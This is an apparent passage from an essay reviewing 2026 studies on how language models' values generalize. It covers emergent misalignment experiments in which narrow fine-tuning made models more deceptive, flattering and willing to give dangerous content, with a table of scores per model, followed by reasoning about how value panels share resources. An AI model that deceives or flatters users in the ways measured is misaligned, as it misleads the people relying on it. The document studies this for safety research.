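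In *Value Entanglement* (2026), people rated sentences for morality and for grammar, and the two ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. Some models gave sentences with worse grammar lower moral ratings. In Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models, which come from three different companies, an item's moral associations also affected estimates of its economic value. The researchers wanted sentences whose morality and grammar people would rate as unrelated, so the comparison somewhat favours people. Still, it is evidence that models from different developers can mix up the same things in the same direction.

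### Whether models' values change in the same way

Fine-tuning experiments test more directly how values carry over to new situations. When researchers train a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code or wrong medical advice, it sometimes begins to behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. If models with similar training generalize alike, the same bad examples should change them in similar ways.

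In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on the same 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, excluding questions on the same subject as the training data. Scores range from 0, if a model's behaviour didn't get worse, to 1, if it got as bad as possible. For example, a model that went from deceiving people half the time to three quarters of the time would score 0.5.

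| Model | Average of all eight behaviours | Deception | Flattery | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.643 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | 0.172 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | 0.083 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 | 0.088 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.032 |
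| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The models changed by very different amounts. Deception increased in all of them, though only trivially in Qwen3.8-27B, while flattery increased a lot in some and hardly at all in others. The training method reached fewer parts of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual design, which may explain why it changed so little.

Leaving out Qwen3.8-27B, we calculate that the patterns of change across all eight behaviours have an average correlation of about 0.92 for two models from the same family and about 0.69 for two from different families. Lineage therefore seems to matter, but models from rival companies also changed in fairly similar ways. Some of the similarity probably comes from the test itself. For instance, few models became much more willing to help with weapons of mass destruction, perhaps because it is unusually hard to get harmful answers to those questions.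 Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Small differences in training sometimes matter a lot. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

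Other differences, such as how the learning rate changes during training, hardly matter. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice using several learning-rate schedules. No schedule produced a model that behaved clearly better and had learned the advice equally well. They also compared fine-tuned models with their base model, question by question. The average correlation in the harmlessness of their answers was at most about 0.3, so a common base model explained less than a tenth of the variation. The data used in later training evidently matters too.

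Later training can also erase earlier differences. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well, another on 230,000 about AI systems behaving badly, and a third on neither. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The copies still differed on questions resembling the documents, but the differences mostly disappeared in realistic conversations and tasks. On one test, the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour behaved better than the one trained on documents about good behaviour.

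This suggests that AI systems given different documents to read may still end up behaving much alike in unfamiliar situations if they then go through the same demanding training. Varying what they read may therefore not make their errors much more independent. But OpenAI tested only one size of model and one kind of document, and describes the results as preliminary.

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) trained simple detectors to identify which moral framework a model was using from its internal activity. A detector trained on a Llama model did not work on a Qwen model, and vice versa. This is some evidence that the two models represent moral frameworks differently, so they could diverge in unfamiliar cases. It doesn't show that they will, because models that work differently inside can still give the same answers.

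Anthropic gave models scenarios in which two legitimate principles conflicted and the developer's written rules didn't make clear which should take priority, and the models behaved differently from one another in many cases. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found that models differed from one another and from a representative sample of people in the moral concerns they relied on, and that these differences increased with capability. That conflicts with the finding in *Utility Engineering* that more capable models have more similar preferences, although the two studies used different questions.

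However, *MORU a benchmark for generalized moral compassion* found that all ten models it tested on moral reasoning under uncertainty were weak at taking precautions about new kinds of entity and at using evidence to judge what a being is capable of. The paper calls this a "shared blind spot". Overall scores ranged from 67.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84.4 percent for GPT-5.2. The questions on these two skills may just be harder, but they are also the closest to those a panel would face if it had to decide how to treat digital minds.

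### How independence can leave less to agree on

Divergence at the extremes makes errors more independent by adding individual error while leaving shared error unchanged, so a compromise among the same number of people becomes less accurate. In the earlier example, people have a shared error of 4 and an individual error of 16, and averaging five of them gives an expected squared error of 7.2. If extreme choices quadruple the individual error to 64, the error correlation falls from 0.2 to about 0.06, but the expected squared error of the five-person average rises to 16.8. It would take 20 people to get back to 7.2.

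Averaging may not be possible anyway, as the hedonist and the preference theorist found. If the members divide the resource instead, the result depends on how much each values what the others do with their shares. Suppose each member values a unit spent by another member at a fraction *q* of a unit spent on their own ideal. With five equal shares, each member gets (1 + 4*q*)/5 of the value they would get from controlling the whole resource. That is 92 percent if *q* is 0.9 and 20 percent if *q* is zero.

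Independent errors don't necessarily raise the expected value of a divided resource either. Suppose only one ideal is worth anything, and each of a panel's five members has a 10 percent chance of holding it. If all five share the same ideal, they have a 10 percent chance of using the whole resource well. If their ideals are independent, the chance that at least one member is right rises to 41 percent, but each member controls only a fifth of the resource. The expected share used well is 10 percent in both cases. Independence makes total failure less likely, but it raises the expected value only if a member who is right can persuade the others or trade with them.

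Trade works poorly between members who want the same resources for different purposes, like the two worshippers who both wanted every temple. Even goals that look compatible can conflict this way. AI Impacts quotes Grace's example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree to make red cubes, but if there isn't enough energy to paint and reshape everything, each will want to use it for their own project.

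Carlsmith mentions "nice" values, which would leave more to agree on even at the extremes because they give some weight to how well things go by other people's standards. A nice hedonist would see some value in a universe of successful ambitious projects because the preference theorist wanted it, so *q* would be above zero. Carlsmith adds that niceness may itself be a narrow target, and that AI systems may not acquire the human kind by default.

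He also mentions values that aim to prevent particular harms. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering could accept either the blissful or the ambitious lives, as long as nobody in them suffered. So five members might agree on which lives nobody should have to live, even if they could never agree on the best possible life.
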